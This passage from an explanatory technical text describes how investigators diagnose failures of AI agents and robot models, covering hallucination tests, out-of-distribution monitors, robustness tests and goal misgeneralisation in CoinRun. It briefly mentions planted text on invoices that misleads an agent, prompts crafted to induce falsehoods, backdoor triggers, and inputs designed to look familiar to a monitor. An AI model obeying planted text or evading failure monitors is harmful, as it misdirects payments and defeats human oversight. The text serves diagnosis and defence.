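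A judge model may well share this weakness and find support where there is none. One safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage that supports each presupposition, and have ordinary software confirm that the passage appears in the log. To support the invented number, the judge would have to quote a line containing it, and the log has no such line.

### Asking again in other words

The check against the evidence shows that an output lacked support, but not whether the model could have produced the right one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. The test starts from a strict definition of a hallucination as a confident error. A model that answers "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe Tuesday" has not hallucinated, because the reader can see that the answer is uncertain.

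Many researchers agree with this distinction but don't apply it. Kim and colleagues found that 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Their re-elicitation test puts the same question to the model under many conditions. These combine paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions about how to answer, and different decoding settings, such as the temperature. Write *c*₀ for the original prompt, *V* for the set of other conditions and *r*(*c*) for the response under condition *c*. If *r*(*c*₀) is correct, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise the question gets exactly one of three labels, with *c* ranging over *c*₀ and everything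 in *V*:

- Semantic illusion: *r*(*c*) is correct for at least one *c*.
- Expressed uncertainty: *r*(*c*) is never correct, and for at least one *c* it expresses uncertainty.
- Confabulation: *r*(*c*) is wrong and confident for every *c*.

The first name comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people who know that the ark was Noah's fail to use that knowledge and answer "two". Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. By analogy, a model that confabulates probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

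These labels apply to questions, not to single answers. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer and then, under one of the other conditions, admits that it doesn't know, the question is labelled "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. But if the first answer was a payment, the system made it without any sign of doubt, and the later admission doesn't change that. An investigator should therefore record the confidence of the original output separately from the test's label.

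#### Why about ten paraphrases are enough

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with short, known answers. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, three or four instructions and five decoding settings. Even with three instructions, each question has 450 conditions, which is far too many for routine use, so they compared the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with those from all 30. With about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a kappa of roughly 0.8, and adding more changed few labels.

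Given this level of agreement, ten paraphrases are enough to estimate how common each type of error is, but they can mislabel an individual semantic illusion as a confabulation. For the median semantic illusion, about five of the 30 paraphrases produced a correct answer from Gemma and about four from Llama. Ten paraphrases picked at random from the 30 would miss all five 11% of the time, and all four 18% of the time. If only one of the 30 produces a correct answer, ten will miss it two times out of three. For a single important error, a label of confabulation is therefore provisional, since one more paraphrase could produce a correct answer and change the label to semantic illusion. Further paraphrases can't change a semantic illusion back to a confabulation, because the correct answer has already been recorded.

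The paraphrases might also have revealed the answer. To check, Kim and colleagues measured how much more probable the correct answer became when a paraphrase replaced the original question. The change was close to zero on average for both illusions and confabulations.

#### When the model may say it doesn't know

The shares of the three labels depend heavily on whether the model is told to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. In the first row below, all three instructions asked only for a short answer. The second row includes a fourth instruction that added this request.

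| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When the prompt invited the models to admit ignorance, almost nine in ten confabulations (cases where the models had stuck to a wrong answer) disappeared, and nearly all of those became expressions of uncertainty. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards guessing. The share of illusions could not have fallen, because one correct answer under any condition is enough for that label.

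This suggests that a company could easily test its purchasing agent by adding an instruction to stop and ask when the account number is uncertain, then replaying the step. If the agent now asks, the company has a possible fix as well as a diagnosis.

#### Whether the labels predict what helps

A label is useful only if it predicts something, such as whether a correction method will work. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. The standard deviation across methods for confabulations was 7.3 percentage points, so a few methods may account for most of those corrections.

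This gap may look circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that survives rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This only partly answers the worry, because a correction method that prompts the model again is rather like one more paraphrase, and so is unlikely to do well on errors that many paraphrases had failed to fix. The methods that supply outside knowledge are a fairer test, though the documents they supply often lack the missing fact. These methods corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, which was more than any other group but less than their own rate for illusions.

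The uncertainty-based detectors were also best at finding errors where the model itself expressed uncertainty, which least need detecting. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave these questions an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for illusions. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. A company buying a hallucination detector should ask for its detection rate on confident errors alone.

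### From answers to actions

Kim and colleagues tested only answers to trivia questions, not actions, so an investigator must adapt re-elicitation to use it on an agent. For the purchasing agent, the investigator would restore the snapshot from just before the payment, connect the agent to a simulated bank, and vary the wording of the task.

As with any replay, the investigator first needs the error rate for the unaltered step. If that rate is low, almost any rewording will seem to correct the error, which will then meet the formal definition of a semantic illusion even though the wording had nothing to do with it. Comparing error rates before and after the rewording is more informative. If the agent errs in 19 of 20 replays of the original and 2 of 20 after a rewording, the wording clearly matters.

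Only the instruction should change. The invoice and the supplier's record are the agent's evidence, so rewriting them would test something else. Each rewording must also call for the same action. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes a five-point scale to check this. A 5 means identical intent and information, a 4 means a small loss that would not change the correct tool call, and a 3 means that some parameter or constraint has become ambiguous. An investigator could discard every rewording that scores below 4.

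An agent also needs some way to express doubt. A payment order has no field for "I'm not sure", so an unsure agent has to ask someone or stop. An agent whose only tools are "look up" and "pay" may be able to do neither. Agents that can ask or stop often go ahead anyway. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) includes a test with 111 requests that each fitted two possible steps equally well. The agent should have done nothing and asked which step the user meant, but it booked a work order for 31 of the requests. When it was shown its progress in other ways, it made between 23 and 45 bookings.

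Questioning a restored copy of the agent, as for a suspected rule violation, also helps here. If the copy gives the supplier's correct account when asked in several ways, but the agent still pays the wrong one, the fault lies somewhere between reading the record and writing the order.

Nobody yet knows how many rewordings an action needs. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public-service scenarios, gives reason to expect more than ten. In one scenario, the model Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. Each model kept the same general type of outcome, such as writing no files, under every rewording. Still, wording can change what an agent does for reasons unrelated to what it knows, so a single corrected run is weak evidence that the agent had the knowledge.

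The label "confabulation" also means something different here. If a model gets a trivia question wrong however it is worded, the error suggests that the model lacks the fact. An agent may repeat an error even with the correct account number on the screen, because it habitually reads the wrong box or because every replay includes a planted line on the invoice. Both errors could therefore look like confabulations. The labels partly predict which fix will work for answers, but whether they do so for actions is also untested.

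### Agreement among repeated samples

If rewording is impractical, the investigator can replay the step unchanged and see how often the results agree. The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and which became widely known through a paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. It samples several answers to the same prompt, often ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

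*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Grouping by meaning keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as disagreement. Account numbers are easy to group because two numbers either match or they don't. If the system pays one account in six of ten replays, a second in three and a third in one, *H* is about 0.90. It is 2.30 if the system pays a different account in every replay, and 0 if it always pays the same one.

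High entropy is a reasonable sign that the agent was guessing, but low entropy isn't evidence that it was right, since an agent that reads the wrong box every time has an entropy of 0. Entropy is best suited to detecting errors that vary from sample to sample, as semantic illusions do. Kim and colleagues found that consistency-based methods corrected these illusions better than other uncertainty-based methods did. Hansen and Wang's seed-variance signal for world models is based on the same idea.

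Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report less encouraging results in *PARALLAX*. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on eleven other models. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among ten samples, had an AUC of 0.54 on each of the two datasets they trusted most. A small classifier trained to predict semantic entropy without the extra sampling scored 0.52 and 0.62 on them. The models assigned about the same probability to wrong answers as to right ones, so there was little uncertainty to detect.

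One study treats only two of its six test collections as fully trustworthy because the other four contain the correct answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a program that compared the text of the right and wrong answers, without looking at any model, reached an AUC of 0.98. One of the study's detectors scored 0.96 on that collection but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. High scores in the older literature may therefore reflect how the tests were built.

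When an agent is tested for consistency across repeated runs, it matters which parts of the runs are compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always behaved the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the runs agreed at 0.87 on which tools to call and in what order, but only at 0.69 on the arguments, the values passed to those tools. Where agreement on tools was high, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was low. Agreement on arguments did not predict success, apparently because most of the differences were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice".

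The first measure would not detect the purchasing agent's error, because the agent calls the right tools in the right order and gets one argument wrong. The investigator should therefore compare only the arguments that determine where the money goes, and ignore the wording of the payment reference. It is also better to start the replays from the suspected step than from the beginning of the task. In Yagubyan's runs, 60% of first differences appeared within the first two steps, and such early differences would make later payments hard to compare.

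### Probes of internal states

The tests that need the most resources use data from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether an answer is a hallucination. Training one requires access to the hidden states and a collection of answers with reliable labels. Once trained, the probe takes little computation to run on each new answer.

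Probes could in principle find errors that leave no trace in the output. Kim and colleagues found that uncertainty signals taken from internal states detected confabulations better than other uncertainty signals did. On one of the two trusted collections in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, two supervised probes had AUCs of about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models.

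Hallucination detectors can fail on data that differ from the data they were trained or tuned on. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, with hallucinations marked by hand. They then tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. All the answers in the table came from Llama 2 7B.

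| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, an early supervised probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, then the leading method | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

On the new data, every detector performed close to chance. This is partly because RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, but in only about half of the other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and its AUC was 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's. A probe can therefore do well on RAGTruth by recognising the task, which doesn't help it detect hallucinations in other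 data.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found similar failures in 2026. A probe trained on their easier trusted collection had an AUC of 0.80 on that collection and 0.52 on RAGTruth. A probe trained on another collection transferred better, reaching 0.73 on the easier one. They also report that no method beat chance on RAGTruth, even after training on it, but their results include a score of 0.78 for one method.

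That last conclusion now looks too pessimistic. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that averaged 0.86 across RAGTruth's three tasks and scored 0.89 when the tasks were pooled. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of the collection's 17,790 answers. These newer probes read the hidden states of a second model that processes the finished text, so they also work for commercial models whose internals are secret. But the training and test labels followed the same annotation rules, so we can't tell from the scores whether a probe has learned to recognise unsupported text or only one set of annotators' habits. The alarm threshold also became less accurate when the probes were used on other data.

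A probe trained on ordinary invoices is least reliable on invoices with strange layouts, where the agent is also most likely to go wrong. Before using a probe as evidence, an investigator should measure its AUC on labelled payments by the same agent, including some with suppliers and layouts kept out of the probe's training data. If the AUC on those payments falls to about 0.5, the investigator can learn nothing from whether the probe flags an unfamiliar invoice.

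### What a positive result leaves open

A payment that fails the check against the evidence is a hallucination, whatever caused it. The other tests narrow down the cause, but none of them rules out generalisation failure or adversarial error.

An error that disappears when the investigator rewords the prompt may have come from unlucky wording, or from wording that somebody chose to cause it. Yao and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a model state a particular falsehood. Such a prompt might well look like a semantic illusion in the re-elicitation test, because a paraphrase would replace the words that the search had found. The investigator should therefore check who wrote the original wording. An attack through the wording is unlikely if it came from the company's own template. If it came from an outsider's email, the investigator should keep the exact text and treat it as a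 possible attack.

False text elsewhere in the input can also lead a model to unsupported conclusions. In HalluWorld, even strong models partly relied on a signpost that contradicted what they could see. In HalluWorld's chess tests, Liu and colleagues added a line of notation that gave the wrong squares for two pieces, next to a correct picture of the board, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. These tests involved no attacker, but an attacker could plant the same kind of text.

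But finding a false line in the input doesn't prove that its falsehood caused the error. In one of the grid worlds, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 28% of questions without a notice board and on 42% with one, although everything on the board was true. The extra text alone seems to have made the task harder. An investigator who suspects a line on an invoice should therefore also replace it with a true line of similar length.

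An error that no rewording removes is just as ambiguous. The model may never have learned the fact, as with birthdays that appear once or not at all in training text, in which case the hallucination is also a failure to generalise in the broad sense. The model may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Or a backdoor may be responsible, if its trigger is in a part of the input that every rewording leaves unchanged. A useful next step is to give the model the missing fact in plain words. If the error stops, missing knowledge is the likely explanation. If the agent still pays the wrong account when given the right account number, more facts won't help, and the investigator should check how unusual the input was and where each part of it came from.

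## Testing for a generalisation failure

To call a wrong payment a generalisation failure, an investigator has to show that the case was unlike the training data and that this difference caused the error. The investigator can show the difference by measuring how far the case lies from the training data. To test whether it caused the error, the investigator can change one feature of the case at a time, or train the system on more cases like it, and see whether the error goes away.

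### Distance from the training data

An invoice can be unusual even if each of its features is ordinary. Suppose the invoices in training averaged 10 items and 20 cm of printed text, with standard deviations of 2 items and 2 cm. Longer lists take up more space, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Two new invoices each list 13 items, but one has 23 cm of text and the other has 17 cm. Both differ from the average by 3 items and 3 cm, so they are equally unusual by a simple distance measure. Unlike the 23 cm invoice, though, the 17 cm invoice breaks the usual pattern, because it has more items than average but less text.

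The Mahalanobis distance takes the pattern into account. Write *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the number of standard deviations by which each feature differs from its average, and *ρ* for the correlation. The squared distance is

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

For the 23 cm invoice, both *z* values are 1.5, and *d*² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36 = 2.5. For the 17 cm invoice, *z*₂ is −1.5, and *d*² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36 = 22.5. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 29% of training invoices are at least as far from the average as the 23 cm one, but about 1 in 77,000 are at least as far from it as the 17 cm one. With more features, the formula becomes *d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*), where *x* is the list of features, *μ* is their average in training and *Σ* is the matrix of their variances and covariances.

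Nobody can list the right features by hand for a robot that works from camera images. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) takes them from inside the vision-language-action model it monitors, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. For each position in the sequence, the features are the numbers that the model's last layer converts into an action. *VLA-FAIL* runs the robot's training data through the model once and records the mean and covariance of these features at each position. While the robot works, the score is the largest *d*² at any position in the current plan.

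These models build each plan by refining random noise, so the numbers would vary even if the robot saw the same scene twice. The monitor therefore computes them from the same noise every time, so that only the observation changes.

A second check in VLA-FAIL measures how closely successive plans agree. The unused end of one plan covers the same moments as the start of the next, so the monitor compares the two predicted paths of the robot's hand. It divides the difference by the hand's speed, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It then averages the result over time, since a robot may have good reason to change its plan once. The alarm goes off if either the distance or the disagreement passes its threshold.

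Seligmann and colleagues tested two models on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination of task and model. They scored each detector by the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of failures caught. Averaged over the twelve combinations, plan disagreement scored 0.89, distance 0.82 and the combined alarm 0.86. The combined alarm did not beat plan disagreement on average, but its scores varied less across tasks. Distance usually raised the alarm earlier. Disagreement worked best when the robot moved jerkily, and distance worked best when the robot repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement.

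Disagreement suggests that the robot is in trouble but does not show why, whereas distance is direct evidence of whether the situation was unfamiliar. A low distance does not prove that the situation was familiar, though, because an attacker may design an input to score as familiar.

A large distance also doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, used a Mahalanobis detector to predict which runs of a robot model called OpenVLA would fail. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful ones, was 0.67 on tasks it had data for and 0.51 on new tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. This is probably because every run of a new task lies far from the old data, whether it succeeds or not. An investigator should therefore check how often the system fails on other cases at the same distance.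 Suppose the purchasing agent gets 5% of familiar invoices wrong. Unfamiliarity is a good explanation for the error if the agent gets 40% of invoices as unusual as this one wrong, but a poor explanation if it gets only 6% of them wrong.

### When the training data are secret or very broad

VLA-FAIL needs the data from the robot's last stage of training. The company with the purchasing agent probably can't get the equivalent data for a commercial language model. Even if it could, training data drawn from much of the web probably includes something like most invoices, so the company would learn little by measuring an invoice's distance from that data.

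One substitute is a record of cases the system has handled well. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a reference set of 50 successful runs, five for each of ten tasks, to set up three of the detectors they compared. The company could likewise use payments that auditors have confirmed. The score would then measure distance from those payments instead of distance from the training data, and a report on the error should state which distance was measured. An invoice in Polish might be unlike anything in the company's record but similar to many invoices in the training data.

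Lee and Har's own method needs no reference set to compute its score, but it needs the model's weights. They make four copies of the model and add a small random change to some of the weights in each. The original and the copies plan from the same observation and the same starting noise, and the score is the variance among their planned actions. These small changes should make little difference to the plan if training firmly settled what to do in that situation, and more if it didn't.

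The tests used simulated tasks in which objects had moved from their usual places. On three sets of tasks, disagreement among the copies predicted failure with AUCs of 0.96, 0.89 and 0.64. A detector that measured distance from the successful runs had AUCs of 0.78, 0.65 and 0.37. The third set was hard for every method, and the distance detector did worse than guessing on it because the failed runs tended to look more familiar than the successful ones.

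A company that can use a model only through a commercial service has neither the weights nor the training data, but it can still test the model on cases it chooses and see where the errors begin.

### Changing one factor at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to ten robot models. It started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed one of seven conditions at a time. The table gives the success rates of three models: OpenVLA-OFT, which has one camera on the robot's wrist and another that views the whole scene; a version of OpenVLA-OFT with only the scene camera; and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence.

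| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the scene camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
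| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

All three models perform almost equally well under the original conditions but have different weaknesses when those conditions change. Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT helps explain one weakness, sensitivity to the position of the scene camera. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view is unaffected when the scene camera is moved, and the version without a wrist camera loses about twice as much performance from that change. With the scene camera blacked out and the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

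An investigator with a single failure can instead start from the failed case and return one condition at a time to normal. For the misread invoice, the investigator can print the same supplier, amount and account number in a familiar layout. If the agent pays the wrong account in 12 of 20 replays of the original and in none of 20 with the familiar layout, the layout matters. If the error rate hardly changes, the investigator can go back to the original layout and return the scan quality, language or currency to normal instead.

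#### Factors that act together

Two changes in conditions can together reduce a model's success more than their separate effects suggest. If moving the camera and adding image noise each cut success to 80% of its normal rate, and their effects were independent, the two together would cut it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each, and found that joint success was consistently lower than independent effects would produce.

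If the agent misreads a document only when the scan is faint and the layout is unfamiliar, correcting either factor removes the error, so whichever one is tested looks like the whole cause. Introducing just one of them into a normal case produces no error, which makes it look irrelevant. Testing in both directions shows that the error depends on the combination.

#### When no change is a bad sign

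A small drop in success can mean that a model is largely ignoring the input that was changed, rather than that it is robust to the change. Rewording the instruction did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT because the model was hardly using the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks barely moved. They also changed which object the robot had to fetch, from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, for example. Success fell almost to zero across the models they tested, and the robots tended to go on fetching the original object.

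Changes in layout caused a similar problem. Several models performed well when the testers added distracting objects, but much worse when the testers moved the target. The models seem to have learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like.

One-factor tests should include some changes that ought to alter the agent's action. If the investigator replaces the account number in the supplier's record with another valid one, the agent should pay the new account. An agent that still pays the old account was not using the record, even if it acted consistently when only the layout changed.

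#### Newer models, and a limit

One model's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's, even when the models are only a year apart. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a newer model that succeeds on 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks overall and on 96.2% of those with a changed starting pose, which had been the worst condition for π0. The newer model still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects.

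The size of a drop also depends on how far the testers changed each factor, and no common scale equates a 15-degree camera shift with a given change in lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus variants, but warns that the types of change differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not establish a cause. Replaying the same episode with and without one change avoids this problem because it tests only whether that change matters in that episode.

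### Adding the missing data

If a gap in the training data caused an error, filling the gap should remove it. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful robot runs under varied conditions and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but the gain was uneven:

- with a moved camera, from 55.6% to 92.8%
- with image noise, from 78.6% to 89.3%
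- with a changed layout, from 68.7% to 77.6%
- with a changed starting pose, from 21.7% to 30.3%

The camera result is good evidence that the model had lacked suitable examples and could learn from them. The starting-pose result is harder to interpret, because the new data may have covered too few poses, or the model may be unable to learn the skill from demonstrations of this kind. A failed repair therefore does not rule out a generalisation failure.

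A successful repair is not conclusive either. Extra training might have fixed the error regardless of what the new examples contained, so the investigator should train a second copy for just as long on familiar cases. If the error disappears from both copies, the repair did not depend on the missing cases. The new examples may also fix only cases that closely resemble them, as happened with KataGo's extra training on ring positions. To check, the investigator can leave some of the unfamiliar cases out of training and test on those.

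Repairing an error through training does not rule out hallucination or adversarial error. For example, training an agent on invoices with planted text, along with the correct responses, might well stop it obeying such text, but the original error would still be adversarial. The test also has to measure decisions, because better predictions do not always lead to better actions. Hansen and Wang found this when they collected new data for their world model.

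A company that can't retrain its model can put a few worked examples in the prompt instead. For the misread invoice, these would be other invoices in the same layout with the correct account numbers marked. If the errors stop, the model can read the layout when given examples of it. Examples from a familiar layout serve as the control, since any worked example might improve the agent's accuracy.

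### Naming the type of failure

All these tests are run after the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a monitor designed to predict a robot's failure before it happens and name its type. The monitor is a small network that reads the robot model's hidden states at every step. It gives a score for the risk of failure and a probability for each of ten failure types, such as failing to grasp an object, choosing the wrong object or getting stuck.

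The released dataset contains 3,180 labelled episodes from simulated tasks. About half are failures, and a Gemini model labelled the type and time of each failure from the video. The monitor was also tested on 399 runs of a real robot arm.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained the monitor only on the part of a failed run before the mistake becomes visible. They reasoned that including later steps would train it to recognise a run that has already failed instead of what leads to failure. In their simulated tests with the most tasks, including those steps made early detection much worse.

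#### Error bounds on unseen tasks

To choose the alarm's threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues have the user set the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the lowest acceptable rate of early detection, which is the share of failures in which the alarm sounds no later than the mistake. Their method tries many thresholds on labelled episodes and uses exact binomial tests to discard any that might miss either target. With at least 90% probability, every remaining threshold meets both targets. If none remains, the method gives no threshold.

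That guarantee covers only new episodes that resemble the labelled ones. To see what happens with episodes that don't, they repeated the process in 14 runs, holding back some tasks in each. The last two columns count only runs in which the method found a threshold.

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Lowest early-detection rate allowed | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm limit held on unseen tasks | Early-detection target held on unseen tasks |
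|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both targets held in all of these runs on familiar tasks but often failed on unseen ones. The targets are also modest, since a monitor that meets the one in the second row may still fail to detect 65% of failures in time. For every early-detection target, the method found no usable threshold in at least half the runs when the false-alarm limit was 10%.

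Two standard ways of setting a threshold did worse on unseen tasks. When the false-alarm limit was between 15% and 50%, they stayed within it in at most 29% of runs. The comparison somewhat favours VLA-TuG, because the standard methods always give a threshold and were therefore tested on all 14 runs, including those where VLA-TuG gave none. Giving no threshold is still useful, since it warns the user before the robot starts work.

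The monitor was also worse at detecting failures early on unseen tasks, but its performance dropped less than a Mahalanobis detector's. Podolinsky and colleagues scored early detection from 0 to 100 over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. When they held back an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, the Mahalanobis detector scored 71 on familiar tasks and 16 on the unseen skill, while VLA-TuG scored 68 and 39.

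#### Accuracy in naming the type

The monitor is much less reliable at identifying a failure's type. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest types, which left seven in simulation, and weighted each type equally. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's first choice was right 20% to 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The correct type was among its top three choices 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. On familiar simulated tasks, its first choice was right about a third of the time. These figures exclude failures for which it raised no alarm.

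The ten types, like the nine causes that Barke and colleagues used, are not enough to determine which of the three labels applies. An investigator can still use the type to choose which factors to vary first. After a failed grasp, for instance, the investigator might begin with the object's position and the arm's starting pose.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Monitors like these check for signs such as strange internal states, changing plans or patterns that preceded earlier failures. An agent that is competently doing the wrong thing may show none of these signs. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

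The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

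VLA-FAIL would probably miss this error, because the agent steadily moves right and its successive plans would agree. Distance might not help either. The new levels break a pattern, much as the 17 cm invoice does, but a detector that uses the agent's internal features can detect this only if those features encode where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's estimate of future reward hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can similarly miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction.

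#### Pulling the goals apart

In the training levels, the goals "reach the coin", "reach the wall at the end" and "move right" all required the same behaviour. Moving the coin ruled out "reach the coin". To distinguish between the other two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

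The agent's internal estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An investigator who relied on that estimate would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the agent's behaviour contradicts that conclusion.

They also used this method on an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze. In a test maze with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had apparently learned to look for yellow things.

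An agent that fails because it is lost needs a different diagnosis from one that is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of its path *τ*. One is that it was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

*P*(goal | *τ*) = *p*(*τ* | goal) / [*p*(*τ* | goal) + *p*(*τ* | no goal)]

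In a small grid world, this probability was above 0.99 for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, because it has to consider every goal the agent might have. An investigator can still check informally whether the agent heads efficiently for the same wrong place from several starting points.

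Another possibility is that the developers rewarded the wrong thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. One can tell it from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the failed episode with the reward used in training. A high score means the reward was at fault, while a low score, as in CoinRun, means the agent learned something other than what the developers rewarded.

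#### Repairing the goal

More varied training data can fix the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level. But someone has to notice which two goals the training data don't distinguish, because thousands of new levels with the coin still at the end would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent with the wrong one.

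#### Later evidence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used the choice between two objects as a systematic test. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most agents learned one goal and then a second. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

Nothing in training had taught the agents what to do with two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing *A* over *B* as

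1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. These preferences often reflected training history, because agents still somewhat favoured features of their first goal after training on a different one. An investigator should therefore ask about every stage of training, not just the latest.

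In these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent pursued colour over shape. It is evidently hard to guess from the type of task which feature an agent has learned to pursue, so it is safer to test the agent in question.

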